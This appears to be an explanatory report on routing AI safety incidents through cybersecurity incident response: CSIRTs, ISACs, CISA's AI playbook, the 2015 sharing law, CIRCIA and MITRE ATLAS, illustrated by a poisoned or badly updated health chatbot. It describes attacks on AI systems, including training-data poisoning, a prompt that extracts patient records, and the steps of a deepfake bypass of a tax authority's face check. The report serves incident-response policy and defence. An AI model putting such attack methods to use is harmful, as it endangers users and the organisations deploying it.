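# Handling AI safety incidents through cybersecurity incident response

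## How cybersecurity incident response works, and why AI incidents were sent to it

An AI safety incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its operators' instructions. Someone then has to take the report, find the cause, limit the damage and warn other organisations that may have the same fault. Cybersecurity has response teams, industry information-sharing centres and, in the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to do this kind of work. Since 2023, several governments and companies have tried to send AI incidents to these organisations or to build similar ones.

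How well cybersecurity incident response handles an AI incident depends a good deal on the cause. Suppose a company's health chatbot starts recommending a dangerous dose of a common painkiller. An outsider may have broken into the company's files and altered the medical texts it uses to train the model, a form of tampering that security researchers call data poisoning. Or the company's own engineers may have accidentally released a faulty update. The advice is equally dangerous to users in either case.

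A user who complains cannot tell poisoning from a faulty update, and for the first few hours the company may not be able to either. Once someone suspects poisoning, the security team is the obvious choice to handle the case. No team is the obvious choice for a faulty update. The complaint might go to customer support, product engineers, model safety staff or lawyers, and each group might assume that another is handling it.

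### Response teams, sharing centres and the national agency

A computer security incident response team (CSIRT) takes reports of security incidents from a defined group of people or organisations, its "constituency", and helps to contain them. Companies, ministries and whole countries can have one. The *Good Practice Guide for Incident Management*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, describes the process from start to finish. Most reports come by e-mail, though a team can also detect incidents through its own network monitoring. The team gives each report a reference number and links it to any earlier report of the same incident. In the next step, triage, handlers check whether the report describes an IT security incident, whether it affects their constituency and falls within their mandate, how serious it is and how fast it could spread. They classify it, usually with little information,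 and assign it to someone.

Resolution takes the longest. The handlers notify the parties likely to be worst affected, collect logs, work out what happened and propose a remedy to each party. They then check whether anyone has acted on it and whether the service is back to normal. They usually have to repeat these steps. A CSIRT usually can't order anyone to act. It can advise the victim to switch off a service, or ask an internet provider to filter traffic and keep its records, but ENISA considers it optimistic to expect others to carry out even most of the team's proposals. At closure, the team tells the parties what it found and archives the file. It later reviews the more instructive cases.

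The two chatbots would be handled differently from triage onward. In ENISA's flow chart, handlers forward a report from outside their constituency to the team that serves it, if they know of one. They reject a report that turns out not to be a security incident, and the chart doesn't show them referring it to any other kind of body. They would therefore reject the faulty update as soon as they understood it. The guide is old, and a team could easily add a referral step, but it would need to know where to send the report. ENISA's advice to archive rejected reports is useful because a handler who rejects a chatbot complaint may learn hours later that someone did tamper with the data.

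An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is a membership body, typically a non-profit and usually for one industry, through which organisations exchange threat information. While a CSIRT handles an incident, an ISAC mainly works to warn other organisations, such as banks or power companies, before they are affected. The National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs* traces the idea to a presidential directive of May 1998, after which the federal government asked each critical infrastructure sector to set up such a body. Most ISACs can issue warnings and take incident reports around the clock. The council, which is the ISACs' own association, also says that many of them move faster than their government partners. It now has 28 member organisations, whose remit covers physical threats "and other hazards" as well as hacking.

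National bodies sit above both, but their authority varies by organisation. They can give orders to federal agencies. The U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions* describes a binding operational directive as "a compulsory direction to an agency", and the next section lets the Secretary of Homeland Security, whose department includes CISA, use such directives to make agencies report security incidents to a federal incident centre. With private companies, CISA depends much more on cooperation. CISA's *Information Sharing and Awareness* describes programmes for exchanging information with the firms that own most of the country's critical infrastructure, with state and local governments, and with partners abroad.

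### How far a report may travel

A company that has just had a bad week will tell others about it more readily if it can control who hears. The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) gives it a simple way to do so. The company, as the source, puts a coloured label on the information, and the label sets out how far recipients may pass it on. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association of such teams, maintains the standard. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* has four labels, with a stricter variant of one of them:

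| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | The individual recipients only, for example the people present at a meeting |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's own organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

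Anyone who wants to share information more widely than its label allows must ask the source. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) explains how this applies inside an ISAC. If a member sends the ISAC a warning labeled AMBER, the ISAC's management may circulate it to the other members, but an ordinary member may not circulate AMBER information to them. If the warning is labeled AMBER+STRICT, the management also needs the source's permission first.

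The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is not legally binding, and its labels do not override freedom-of-information law. It works because people who break it stop receiving information. The White House's *Federal Government Use of TLP* (2024) commits the US government to honouring the labels largely for this reason. According to FS-ISAC's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations*, the financial sector's ISAC has written them into its operating rules.

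The Traffic Light Protocol is probably the part of cybersecurity incident response that carries over to AI incidents most easily. Its labels specify who may see information, regardless of what caused the incident, so a company could mark a note about its faulty update AMBER today without any change to the standard. The GREEN label is harder to apply because it limits sharing to a "community". If the source has not defined that community, FIRST tells recipients to assume it means the cybersecurity community. Security staff could then circulate a GREEN warning about a misbehaving chatbot, but safety researchers at a rival developer, who might be best able to use it, would not clearly be entitled to see it.

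### What counts as an incident

Security specialists try to protect three properties of information: integrity, meaning that nobody has improperly changed or destroyed it; confidentiality, meaning that only people with permission can see it; and availability, meaning that people can reliably get it when they need it. The federal definition of an incident, at 44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(2), covers any occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority," any of these properties, whether of information or of an information system. It also covers any occurrence that is "a violation or imminent threat of violation" of law, of security policies or procedures, or of acceptable use policies.

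The poisoned chatbot clearly meets the jeopardy part of the definition, because an intruder altered the company's data without authority. The faulty update does not meet it, because the engineers were authorized to change their own model and a bad answer is not an improper modification of information as the U.S. Code uses the term.

The part of the definition about violations is more promising, because it requires neither an intruder nor damage to a security property. Read literally, it would cover an update that broke a consumer-protection law. It is doubtful how far that reading would hold, because the definition belongs to a part of the code about the information security of federal agencies, and everything it lists apart from "law" is a rule about security or acceptable use. A company lawyer would therefore have good grounds to argue that it excludes a faulty update.

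The definition of "incident" in CISA's part of the U.S. Code, Title 6, is narrower still. It covers only events that jeopardize information or information systems, with the same condition that they do so "without lawful authority". The definition doesn't stop CISA staff from taking a company's call about a bad update, but the event would not be an "incident" under the statute.

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the main US guidance for response teams. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, finalised it in April 2025 as Revision 3 of Special Publication 800-61, replacing a version from 2012 (NIST, 2025). It quotes the two-part definition of an incident and builds up to it in steps. An event is anything observable that involves computing assets. An adverse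 event is one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause, so a power cut qualifies. The guidance covers only adverse *cybersecurity* events, which need further analysis to determine whether they are incidents. The faulty update is plainly an adverse event, but it is hard to tell whether it is a cybersecurity event. The publication's seven examples, which include ransomware and phishing, give little help because they all describe something that "an attacker" does.

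Revision 3 also changed the response life cycle, the standard picture of the order in which the work happens. The 2012 version had four phases in a loop:

- preparation
- detection and analysis
- containment, eradication and recovery
- post-incident activity

The older model suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and a separate team could deal with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so Nelson and colleagues spread the work across the whole organisation and arrange it by the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general scheme for managing security risk. Three functions are continuous and count as preparation in a broad sense: Govern (set policy and responsibilities), Identify (understand the risks) and Protect (put safeguards in place). The other three, Detect, Respond and Recover, make up the response itself. People share lessons from every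 function as soon as they learn them, rather than collecting them at the end as in the older model.

Much of this would work for the faulty update. The company would still have to notice the problem, decide who has the authority to take the chatbot offline, restore the earlier version and tell its customers. Revision 3 also recommends considering other kinds of risk, including safety and AI, when making decisions during an incident. But that recommendation applies once an incident is under way. The update would first have to enter the process through the Detect function, which is about finding "possible cybersecurity attacks and compromises".

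### Why reuse these institutions, and a first doubt

The argument for sending AI incidents to cybersecurity incident response is mostly practical. The staff already exist, can be reached at night, and know how to preserve evidence, run a case involving a dozen parties and write warnings that other people can act on. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) dates NIST's guidance for them back to 1991. Competitors that would not normally share information have also become used to exchanging bad news under TLP labels, a habit that takes years to form.

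The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 sharing law) also gives companies privacy and liability protections when they share data about cyber threats and vulnerabilities with the government or each other. These protections depend on Congress renewing the law. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that the law lapsed during the government shutdown of autumn 2025 and again early in 2026, and that Congress has since kept it going with short extensions. The current extension runs to 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House has passed a renewal to 2035 as part of the annual defence bill, which had stalled in the Senate.

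The law's scope matters more here than its expiry date. According to MeriTalk's summary, it protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators and defensive measures". That seems to cover a description of how the intruder got at the chatbot's training data but not an account of how the company's own engineers broke the chatbot, so a cautious legal department might well advise against sending that account.

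Reuse also avoids the need for a new agency. Congress would have to create, fund and staff one, and it has struggled to renew even a sharing law that industry broadly supports. New bodies can also operate under existing law. The Treasury Department's Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse where companies and agencies work together to find and patch vulnerabilities quickly, relies on the protections of the 2015 law, according to the trade associations' letter to House leaders, quoted by Federal News Network. NIST is also building on its existing guidance. It described AI systems as "both targets and sources of risk" for a workshop in May 2026, and said the results would inform updates to existing guidelines as well as new recommendations.

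The first doubt is that the definitions and the tools both assume an intruder. Nelson told the same workshop that the working definition NIST shares with a CISA playbook covers an AI system that is the victim or target of an incident, but not one in the role of deceiver. Training for response staff also tends to assume an intruder. *Introduction to Computer Security Incident Response Teams (CSIRTs)* (2023) is a guidebook for new employees, published by DCAF, a Geneva foundation that works on security governance. It covers the process from receiving a report to closing a ticket, with headings for indicators of attack, malware analysis, "An intruder's signature" and "Identifying an attacker".

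An analyst with that training could help a great deal with the poisoned chatbot by reconstructing the break-in and perhaps finding a culprit. The faulty update left no malware to analyze and no foreign address in the logs, so the evidence would be in the company's training runs, test results and release decisions. A security team may have neither access to this evidence nor practice in reading it.

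## CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published on 14 January 2025, is a guide to reporting attacks on AI systems. It is for companies that develop AI models, companies that provide them to others and organisations that use them. Reports go to the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership in which CISA works with companies, other federal agencies and foreign governments. The playbook is voluntary and does not change any existing legal duties.

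AI safety, which CISA describes as covering "risks to human life, health, property, or the environment", is outside the playbook's intended scope, as are fairness and ethics. This limit matters a great deal for the health chatbot. CISA tells companies to deal with risks to life and health promptly under their own procedures, but it does not name another agency for them to call.

### The two exercises behind it

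CISA developed the playbook through two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented incident. Microsoft hosted the first in Reston, Virginia, on 13 June 2024. The four-hour exercise brought together more than 50 AI experts from government and industry, according to *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024), a notice from WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing centre. WaterISAC called it the federal government's first exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, hosted the second in San Francisco that September. CISA used it to test a draft of the playbook with AI companies and with critical infrastructure operators that were building AI into their work. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said in the agency's press release that about 150 specialists took part across the two exercises.

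CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes the exercises as a way to capture "information beyond conventional cybersecurity incidents". This probably refers to details that an ordinary incident report leaves out, such as which model was running and what data it was trained on, rather than to AI failures of every kind. The objectives listed below it are mostly about "cyber incidents involving an AI-enabled system".

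The press release also gives some idea of whom CISA consulted. It carries endorsements from Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, HiddenLayer, Protect AI and Stability AI. Only Stability AI is mainly a model developer, and its endorsement came from its chief information security officer. Five endorsements don't show everyone who took part, but if most participants were security staff, that would help explain why the playbook focuses on security.

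### Following one report through the process

If the chatbot company discovers that someone has altered its medical texts, it can e-mail the JCDC, whether or not it is a JCDC partner. It can also use CISA's encrypted web form for incidents, though a partner that does so should e-mail its JCDC contact as well. Details of an unpublished exploit go through a separate vulnerability page because they are too sensitive for ordinary e-mail.

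The playbook comes with a checklist for the report. Its nine headings ask for the following, among other things:

| Heading | What CISA wants to know |
|---|---|
| Description | Whether this is an incident, an attempt, suspicious activity or a vulnerability; where the information came from; how sure the reporter is |
| First detection | How the attacker got in; internet addresses, file fingerprints and times |
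| System and network vulnerabilities | Flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and serious ones that they may exploit |
| Affected AI systems | Model name, version, task and design; training data; developer; connected agents and software |
| Affected users or victims | How many, where and in which sector; what information they lost; the type and severity of harm |
| Broader impacts | Spread through the network; stolen data; effects on suppliers, business and critical infrastructure |
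| Mitigations | What the company has done, for example restoring an earlier model |
| Attribution | The attacker's identity, if known, and methods, tools and attempts to cover tracks |
| Technical data | Prompts used in the attack and the model's responses; links to earlier attacks or malware |

CISA accepts partial reports and asks partners to share "early and often", because the root cause of an AI problem can be hard to find. The checklist also covers activity that the reporter only suspects is malicious. A company that still can't tell poisoning from a bad update could therefore report what it knows on the first day, if it has some reason to suspect an attack.

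CISA then triages and analyses the report. Its staff check the information, combine it with what others have sent, remove identifying details and add context, which CISA calls enrichment. They may also go back to the company or bring in other partners. Afterwards, CISA can publish a warning, or pass the findings to industry, other agencies and foreign partners within the limits of the TLP label. It can also notify other victims, share ways of detecting the attack, and work with others against the attacker's servers. This could be very useful in the case of the poisoned chatbot, because if the same intruder had altered texts at two other health companies, CISA might be the only organisation with all three reports.

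Now suppose the company sends the same form about its own engineers' mistake. The headings on affected systems, users and mitigations would work well. CISA would learn which model gave the bad advice, how many people saw it, how serious the harm was and whether restoring the old version fixed it. But the company would have to leave the attribution section blank and most of the detection section too. The form also has no heading for how the company tested the update or who approved the release, which is the information that would help another developer most. CISA has also said that it doesn't intend the playbook for this kind of case, so the report would most likely end up back with the company.

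A less obvious problem with the safety exclusion is that CISA defines safety by the type of harm but a security incident by what happened to the system, so the poisoned chatbot falls under both. CISA could help the company trace the intruder and warn other possible targets, but the company would have to handle the danger to patients through its own procedures. It would need to decide when to switch the chatbot off and how to reach the people who had already taken its advice.

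### Testing the definition, clause by clause

The playbook defines an AI cybersecurity incident as an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" one of the three security properties (confidentiality, integrity or availability) and does so "without lawful authority". The thing at risk can be an AI system, another system that it enables or creates, or information stored on either. This definition closely follows the federal definitions in the previous section but adds the AI system as the thing at risk.

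Two cases with the same damage but different causes show the effect of each clause most clearly. In one, an intruder changes the dosage figures in the chatbot's medical texts. In the other, an engineer whose job is to maintain those texts loads a new table with a misplaced decimal point. Both put the same wrong number in the same file, and after retraining, the chatbot recommends the same dangerous dose.

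Both versions meet the requirement for "an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardizes." Because the definition includes "imminently," a company need not wait for harm and could report altered texts that it caught the night before retraining.

*Confidentiality, integrity or availability.* The intruder has plainly damaged the integrity of the data, and the engineer probably has too. A wrong dose is an improper change in the everyday sense, but a strict reader might reply that an authorized employee made it in the normal way. The decimal point error is still a stronger case than a training method that turns out badly, because the engineer put a false figure into a file.

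*The AI system, systems that it enables or creates, and information stored on them.* The retrained model is an AI system, so the intruder's version and the engineer's both meet this condition once the bad figure has affected the model. Before that, the answer for either may depend on where the company keeps its texts. If they are on an ordinary file server, someone has to decide whether that server is part of the AI system.

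The two versions differ on *without lawful authority*, because the intruder had no right to touch the files and the engineer did. A lawyer could argue that the company had authorized its engineer to edit the texts but not to corrupt them, but hardly any employer authorizes mistakes, so that reading would make almost every botched update at every company a cybersecurity incident. The phrase would then exclude very little.

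The case is harder if an engineer skips the review that company rules require before anyone changes medical data, because it is less clear that this engineer had authority to make the change. Whether a dangerous chatbot is a matter for CISA might then depend on how the company had written its internal rules, which is an odd basis for the decision.

CISA used different wording for the first exercise. Friedman (2024), in *CISA, industry partners conduct artificial intelligence tabletop exercise to inform upcoming playbook*, quoted its focus as incidents that "actually or imminently jeopardize the confidentiality, integrity, or availability of the AI system" and related systems. The playbook adds the condition "without lawful authority." Under the exercise wording, the engineer's mistake would have a good chance of qualifying as an incident.

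There is little evidence that CISA began with a broader idea and narrowed it after hearing from participants. The sentence describes the subject of a four-hour exercise, and nobody had to use it to decide whether to accept a report, so its drafter may have just left out a phrase that seemed too legal. According to WaterISAC, the exercise simulated a cybersecurity incident. The difference matters mainly because it shows how much those three words narrow the scope.

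### What the 2015 sharing law protects

A company that gives CISA a frank account of a break-in takes several legal risks, and the 2015 sharing law deals with most of them. CISA explains that sharing does not waive legal privilege or the protection of proprietary information. The public can't obtain the report through a freedom-of-information request, and regulators can't use it for enforcement. The law also protects companies from liability for information they share through a process run by the Department of Homeland Security, so a careful lawyer would want to confirm that a particular e-mail address or form belongs to this process.

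Some of the protections apply between companies. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), where "CISA" means the law rather than the agency, lists an antitrust exemption for competitors that exchange threat information and protection for companies that monitor their own systems for security purposes. According to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), companies have relied heavily on the provision that lets them share information "notwithstanding" other laws, because it spares them from checking each exchange against every other statute.

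These protections cover only the sharing of information, so they would not shield the chatbot company from a lawsuit by a patient who took the wrong dose.

The protections also cover only defensive measures, such as a filter that blocks an attack, and cyber threat indicators. The statute defines a cyber threat indicator as information needed to describe or identify things such as an attacker's scouting, a security vulnerability, a way of defeating a security control, or the harm an incident has caused. The list ends with other attributes of a cybersecurity threat, a term the statute ties to an unauthorized effort to harm an information system or the information on it. CISA says that AI-related information is protected only to the extent that it fits one of these two categories.

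Whether a report of harmful model behaviour would qualify therefore depends on what caused the behaviour. The intruder's internet address and a sample of the altered texts should qualify easily. A prompt that tricks the chatbot into revealing another patient's records would probably qualify too, because it gets around a security control. It is less clear whether a prompt that only gets the chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose would qualify. The company would have to argue that its safeguard against bad medical advice is a *security* control, and the statute's language is about protecting systems and information rather than the people who use them.

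The engineer's decimal-point error doesn't qualify on any natural reading. But the law may protect some of what the company shares before it finds the error. The statute's description of a vulnerability includes anomalous activity that appears to indicate one, and a chatbot that suddenly starts giving dangerous advice for no known reason might fit. If so, the company could share its observations while tampering was still a serious possibility. Once its engineers had found the error, anything more it shared about the cause would be hard to bring under the law. This is unfortunate, because other developers would need the later report to know what to check.

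### A law that keeps expiring

The law's original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, and a bill of 12 November revived it until 30 January 2026, as Perkins Coie reported. After a second lapse of a few days, President Trump signed an extension on 3 February that ran to 30 September 2026 and applied retroactively from the original expiry, according to Wiley Rein. A company that shared information during a lapse was therefore protected, but it could not have known at the time that it would be. The February extension did not change any of the law's definitions, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026).

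The law is still in force in early December 2026, but its current extension ends on 11 December. That extension was part of a stopgap funding bill, so whether the law is extended again depends on a budget dispute that has little to do with cybersecurity. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that lawmakers returned on 30 November without an agreed plan, though another stopgap looked inevitable. The top Democrat on the House appropriations committee wanted one that ran until February, and the White House suggested 31 March. Congress would have to include the sharing law in the new bill, as it did in September.

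The longer renewal faces a different obstacle, because Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that a long-term bill must include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Supporters hope to get around the stalemate through the renewal in the House's annual defence bill. In early December, Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*, which is mainly about another part of that bill, reported that negotiations were in their final stage and that party leaders were considering combining the defence bill with the funding bill.

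According to MeriTalk, the House text would add a definition of AI to the law and update the government's sharing procedures. MeriTalk mentions no change to what counts as a threat indicator. If there is none, the engineer's mistake would be no better protected in 2035 than it is now.

It is unclear how much harm the lapses do. Trade associations say, with good reason, that companies need legal certainty to share quickly. But Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) judged that the autumn 2025 lapse had only a limited effect on sharing. Established partners may have kept sharing and trusted Congress to fix the problem. A new group without that history could find this harder. Perkins Coie also says that the law settles doubts about taking part in sharing centres, so the planned AI centre would have a particular interest in a long renewal.

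### Mandatory reports under CIRCIA

Everything so far has been voluntary, but the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will make some reports compulsory once CISA has a final rule in place. Companies will generally have 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident after they reasonably believe it happened, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA estimated that its proposed rule would apply to about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Those sectors include healthcare and information technology, so the rule might well cover a chatbot company of any size.

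CISA's incident reporting rule is late. Hunton describes the delays in *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). CISA published its proposal in April 2024, missed the legal deadline of October 2025, and then set a target of May 2026. It planned public meetings for that spring, had to postpone them when its parent department ran out of funding, and held them in June with more than 1,200 participants. It missed a further target in September. CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026). In *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027.

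It will probably not help with AI failures that have no attacker. The incident definition that National Law Review quotes also includes the condition "without lawful authority", so the engineer's mistake does not qualify, for the same reason. The definition is also narrower than the playbook's in one respect. It leaves out "imminently", so an attempted intrusion that the company blocked would not trigger a report.

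An incident can qualify as substantial if it seriously affects safety, but this test applies only to an occurrence that already meets the definition of an incident. Harm to patients could make the poisoning serious enough to report, while the same harm from a misplaced decimal point would not count. The final text could differ from the proposal, since commenters asked CISA for clearer definitions. They also asked for lighter reporting burdens, which makes a broader rule unlikely.

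### CISA's capacity, and the playbook since 2025

CISA has lost staff since the playbook came out. Press reports in 2025 said that about 1,000 people, close to a third of the agency, had left that year. The playbook depends on skilled analysts more than most guidance does, because a company that reports a poisoned model needs someone at CISA who can interpret training data as well as network logs. Reports to the JCDC may still be answered, but the departures make it harder to imagine CISA taking on a second category of AI incidents that it has already placed outside the playbook.

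CISA has kept improving its tools for ordinary attacks. On 9 November 2026 it introduced a more detailed incident form, separate from the CIRCIA rule. According to MeriTalk, the form has questions on malware, social engineering, hacking and insider threats, and uses MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, to help CISA match reports that would otherwise look unrelated. This should help with the poisoned chatbot. For the engineer's mistake, the closest fit would be the question on insider threats, which is awkward for an honest error.

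It is hard for outsiders to judge how much companies have used the playbook. Reporting is voluntary, and CISA removes identifying details before sharing information, so a warning based on a playbook report might look like any other. The best evidence of the playbook's influence is that NIST has reused the definition in its work on AI incidents.

CISA promised at the launch to update the playbook regularly. A year later, in February 2026, administration officials announced that they were developing an AI security collaboration framework, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Expects Final CIRCIA Rule in September* (2026). CISA has also set up ANCHOR-CI, an alliance meant to widen information sharing between government and critical infrastructure companies. CISA could use either to say where a company should report the engineer's mistake, though the framework's name suggests that it, like the playbook,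 will be limited to security.

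## MITRE ATLAS and its AI Incident Sharing scheme

CISA's playbook excludes the engineer's misplaced decimal point, but MITRE's AI Incident Sharing initiative, which began a few months earlier, seemed to cover it. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, announced on 2 October 2024 that the initiative would handle information about "attacks or accidents" involving AI systems (MITRE, 2024). The initiative is part of MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI, and much of its design comes from that catalogue.

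### How ATLAS works

ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. According to MITRE (2023), its contents come from real attacks and from realistic demonstrations by security groups and red teams, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, the catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems that CISA's new incident form also uses. MITRE built the first version with Microsoft and others, and CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* dates it to 2020.

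ATLAS has four main kinds of entry:

- A *tactic* is something an attacker wants to achieve at one stage of an attack, such as a first foothold in the system.
- A *technique* is a way of achieving it, such as poisoning training data.
- A *mitigation* is a safeguard that can stop a technique from working.
- A *case study* breaks a documented attack or exercise into the techniques the attackers used, in order.

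CyberDefenders counts 16 tactics in ATLAS, 14 of which come from ATT&CK. Of the two new ones, AI Model Access concerns how much of a model the attacker can reach. Someone who can only send it questions has fewer options than someone who holds its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. AI Attack Staging covers preparations such as training a copy of the model to practise on. MITRE also rates each technique by the strength of the evidence for it. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), a "feasible" technique is one that has worked in a research or academic setting.

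The best-known case study concerns the tax authority in Shanghai, which used facial recognition to check who was logging in. Liaghati and Baker (2024), who led ATLAS and MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, describe how two people got past the check and stole $77 million. The steps correspond roughly to four ATLAS tactics:

| What the attackers did | Closest tactic |
|---|---|
| Altered a cheap phone so that it could present a fake video feed | Resource Development |
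| Turned black-market photographs of users into crude videos of a head turning, with the eyes and mouth opening and closing | AI Attack Staging |
| Used the videos and stolen personal details to register accounts and pass the face check | Initial Access |
| Sent invoices through the tax system from a shell company and took the money | Impact |

A bank that checks its customers' faces could use this information to test whether its own app accepts video from an altered phone, and it could ask for a second proof of identity before anyone moves money. The bank wouldn't need to know who the two people were or use the same facial recognition software, because the method would work much the same way against a similar check.

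The engineer's mistake has no equivalent sequence, because the engineer had no aim that a tactic could describe and didn't need to get past any defence. Only the resulting harm would look familiar to someone who knows ATLAS. The catalogue could still help on the first day, when the company doesn't know whether anyone has tampered with its data. Its staff could check for traces of each poisoning technique. If they found none, they would have more reason to examine their own engineers' work.

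### Who can report, and who receives the data

Anyone can submit an incident through a public website. MITRE then considers the submitter's organisation for membership of a trusted community that receives anonymised data about other incidents. IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative* describes this as an exchange, in which companies report their own incidents to get access to data about others. This is a sensible way to discourage companies from taking information without contributing any. The scheme offers less to a patient who wants to report a dangerous dose, because the patient has no organisation for MITRE to admit and no systems to defend.

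According to Liaghati and Baker, an organisation shares its report under a data sharing agreement, and MITRE stores it in a protected database. MITRE can then remove identifying details and pass the information to the trusted community. It can also combine reports to look for trends and display them on a dashboard, although the dashboard was only a concept at launch. MITRE does not offer to help contain the incident, so the chatbot company would still need its own staff, or a response team, to deal with the immediate danger.

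For the engineer's employer, a data sharing agreement has one advantage over the 2015 sharing law, which is that the parties can agree to keep an accident report confidential whether or not its contents count as a cyber threat indicator. But the agreement is a contract and binds only the parties to it, so a court or regulator with the power to demand the report could probably still get it. A cautious legal department might therefore still hesitate to share the report.

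MITRE named 16 organisations that worked on Secure AI, the project behind the scheme:

- five security companies: AttackIQ, BlueRock, Cato Networks, CrowdStrike and HiddenLayer
- three banks, Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Standard Chartered, along with the financial sector's sharing centre, FS-ISAC
- Microsoft, Intel, Fujitsu and Verizon Business
- the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, the hospital company HCA Healthcare and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association

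This is a good group for spreading a warning about an attack, and HCA Healthcare would want to know about a chatbot that gets doses wrong. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are missing, and Microsoft is the only founder that is a major supplier of AI models to the public. People who train large models would probably benefit most from a detailed account of a bad update, and few of them work for the founders.

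### The format of a report

Colter, Bendelac and colleagues based the incident reports on STIX 2.1 (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard format in which security tools exchange threat data (*Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, 2024). A STIX report is a bundle of linked objects that software can read. For the poisoned chatbot, one object might describe the intruder and another the malicious program, with a link recording that the intruder used the program.

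Using STIX is practical because security teams already have software that reads it. Colter and colleagues have also put the ATLAS catalogue into STIX, so an analyst can connect an incident to the techniques involved. SecurityWeek compared the scheme's design to traditional intelligence sharing.

STIX is much better at describing attackers than accidents. Its standard object for a threat actor has fields for the actor's goals, motivation, resources and level of skill. In version 2.1, the standard object for an incident is little more than a placeholder with a name and a description. Users can extend the format, so MITRE could design its own objects for failed tests or release decisions, but other organisations would have to adapt their tools to interpret them.

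### Would it work for an accident?

Colter and colleagues list four kinds of information that can be vital to improving defences. The two versions of the wrong dose show how far each would get:

| Information | An intruder changes the dose | An engineer misplaces the decimal point |
|---|---|---|
| Affected AI artifacts | The chatbot's model and the altered medical texts | The same model and texts |
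| Affected system and users | The chatbot service and the people who took its advice | The same |
| Attacker | Identity, if known, and methods | Nothing to enter |
| Detection | How the company noticed, for example through a complaint or an alert | The same |

An accident report could therefore fill three of the four groups. The website would probably accept it too, because Christina Liaghati, the head of ATLAS, told IT Brew that MITRE had deliberately kept the number of required fields small. An engineer could describe the wrong dose and who saw it without mentioning an attacker.

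Most of the explanation in a report goes in the part about the attacker. An analyst who reads that an intruder used a stolen password to change the medical texts knows what to fix. But an accident report with that part left blank, like CISA's checklist, doesn't cover how the company tested and approved the release. The engineer could describe this in free text, but MITRE would find it hard to compare such descriptions across dozens of companies.

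MITRE's staff have sometimes described the scheme as covering AI incidents broadly and sometimes as focused on attacks. Colter and colleagues call it a "safe space for AI assurance incident sharing", and Liaghati and Baker use "assurance" for a broad set of qualities that includes fairness, reliability and not endangering human life. Yet Liaghati and Baker also said they were concentrating on security that day, and they invited companies to submit their incidents and successful red-team exercises. Liaghati told IT Brew that the scheme answered a need for data on how AI systems are being "attacked in the wild". Most likely, MITRE would welcome accident reports but designed the scheme around the attacks its members knew best.

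One of the new case studies from 2024 concerns Ray, software for running AI workloads. One of its interfaces let people start jobs without checking whether they had permission. According to Colter and colleagues, security scans left this out because of a dispute over whether it was a flaw or a feature. Unknown attackers then used the interface for seven months to steal data and mine cryptocurrency, at an estimated cost of almost $1 billion. The design was just as risky before they found it, and a scheme that also collected accidents and near-misses would have had a reason to take a report then, perhaps from a customer who had left the interface open and noticed in time.

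ATLAS's mitigations are more useful for accidents than its techniques are. MITRE defines a mitigation by its ability to block a technique, but many mitigations also work when nobody is attacking. A guardrail that stops the chatbot from recommending a dose above a safe limit would work whether the intruder or a misplaced decimal point caused the error. Good logs of model activity and a record of where the training data came from would help investigate either case. The engineer's employer might therefore get more from reading the catalogue than from reporting to the scheme.

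### What aviation collects

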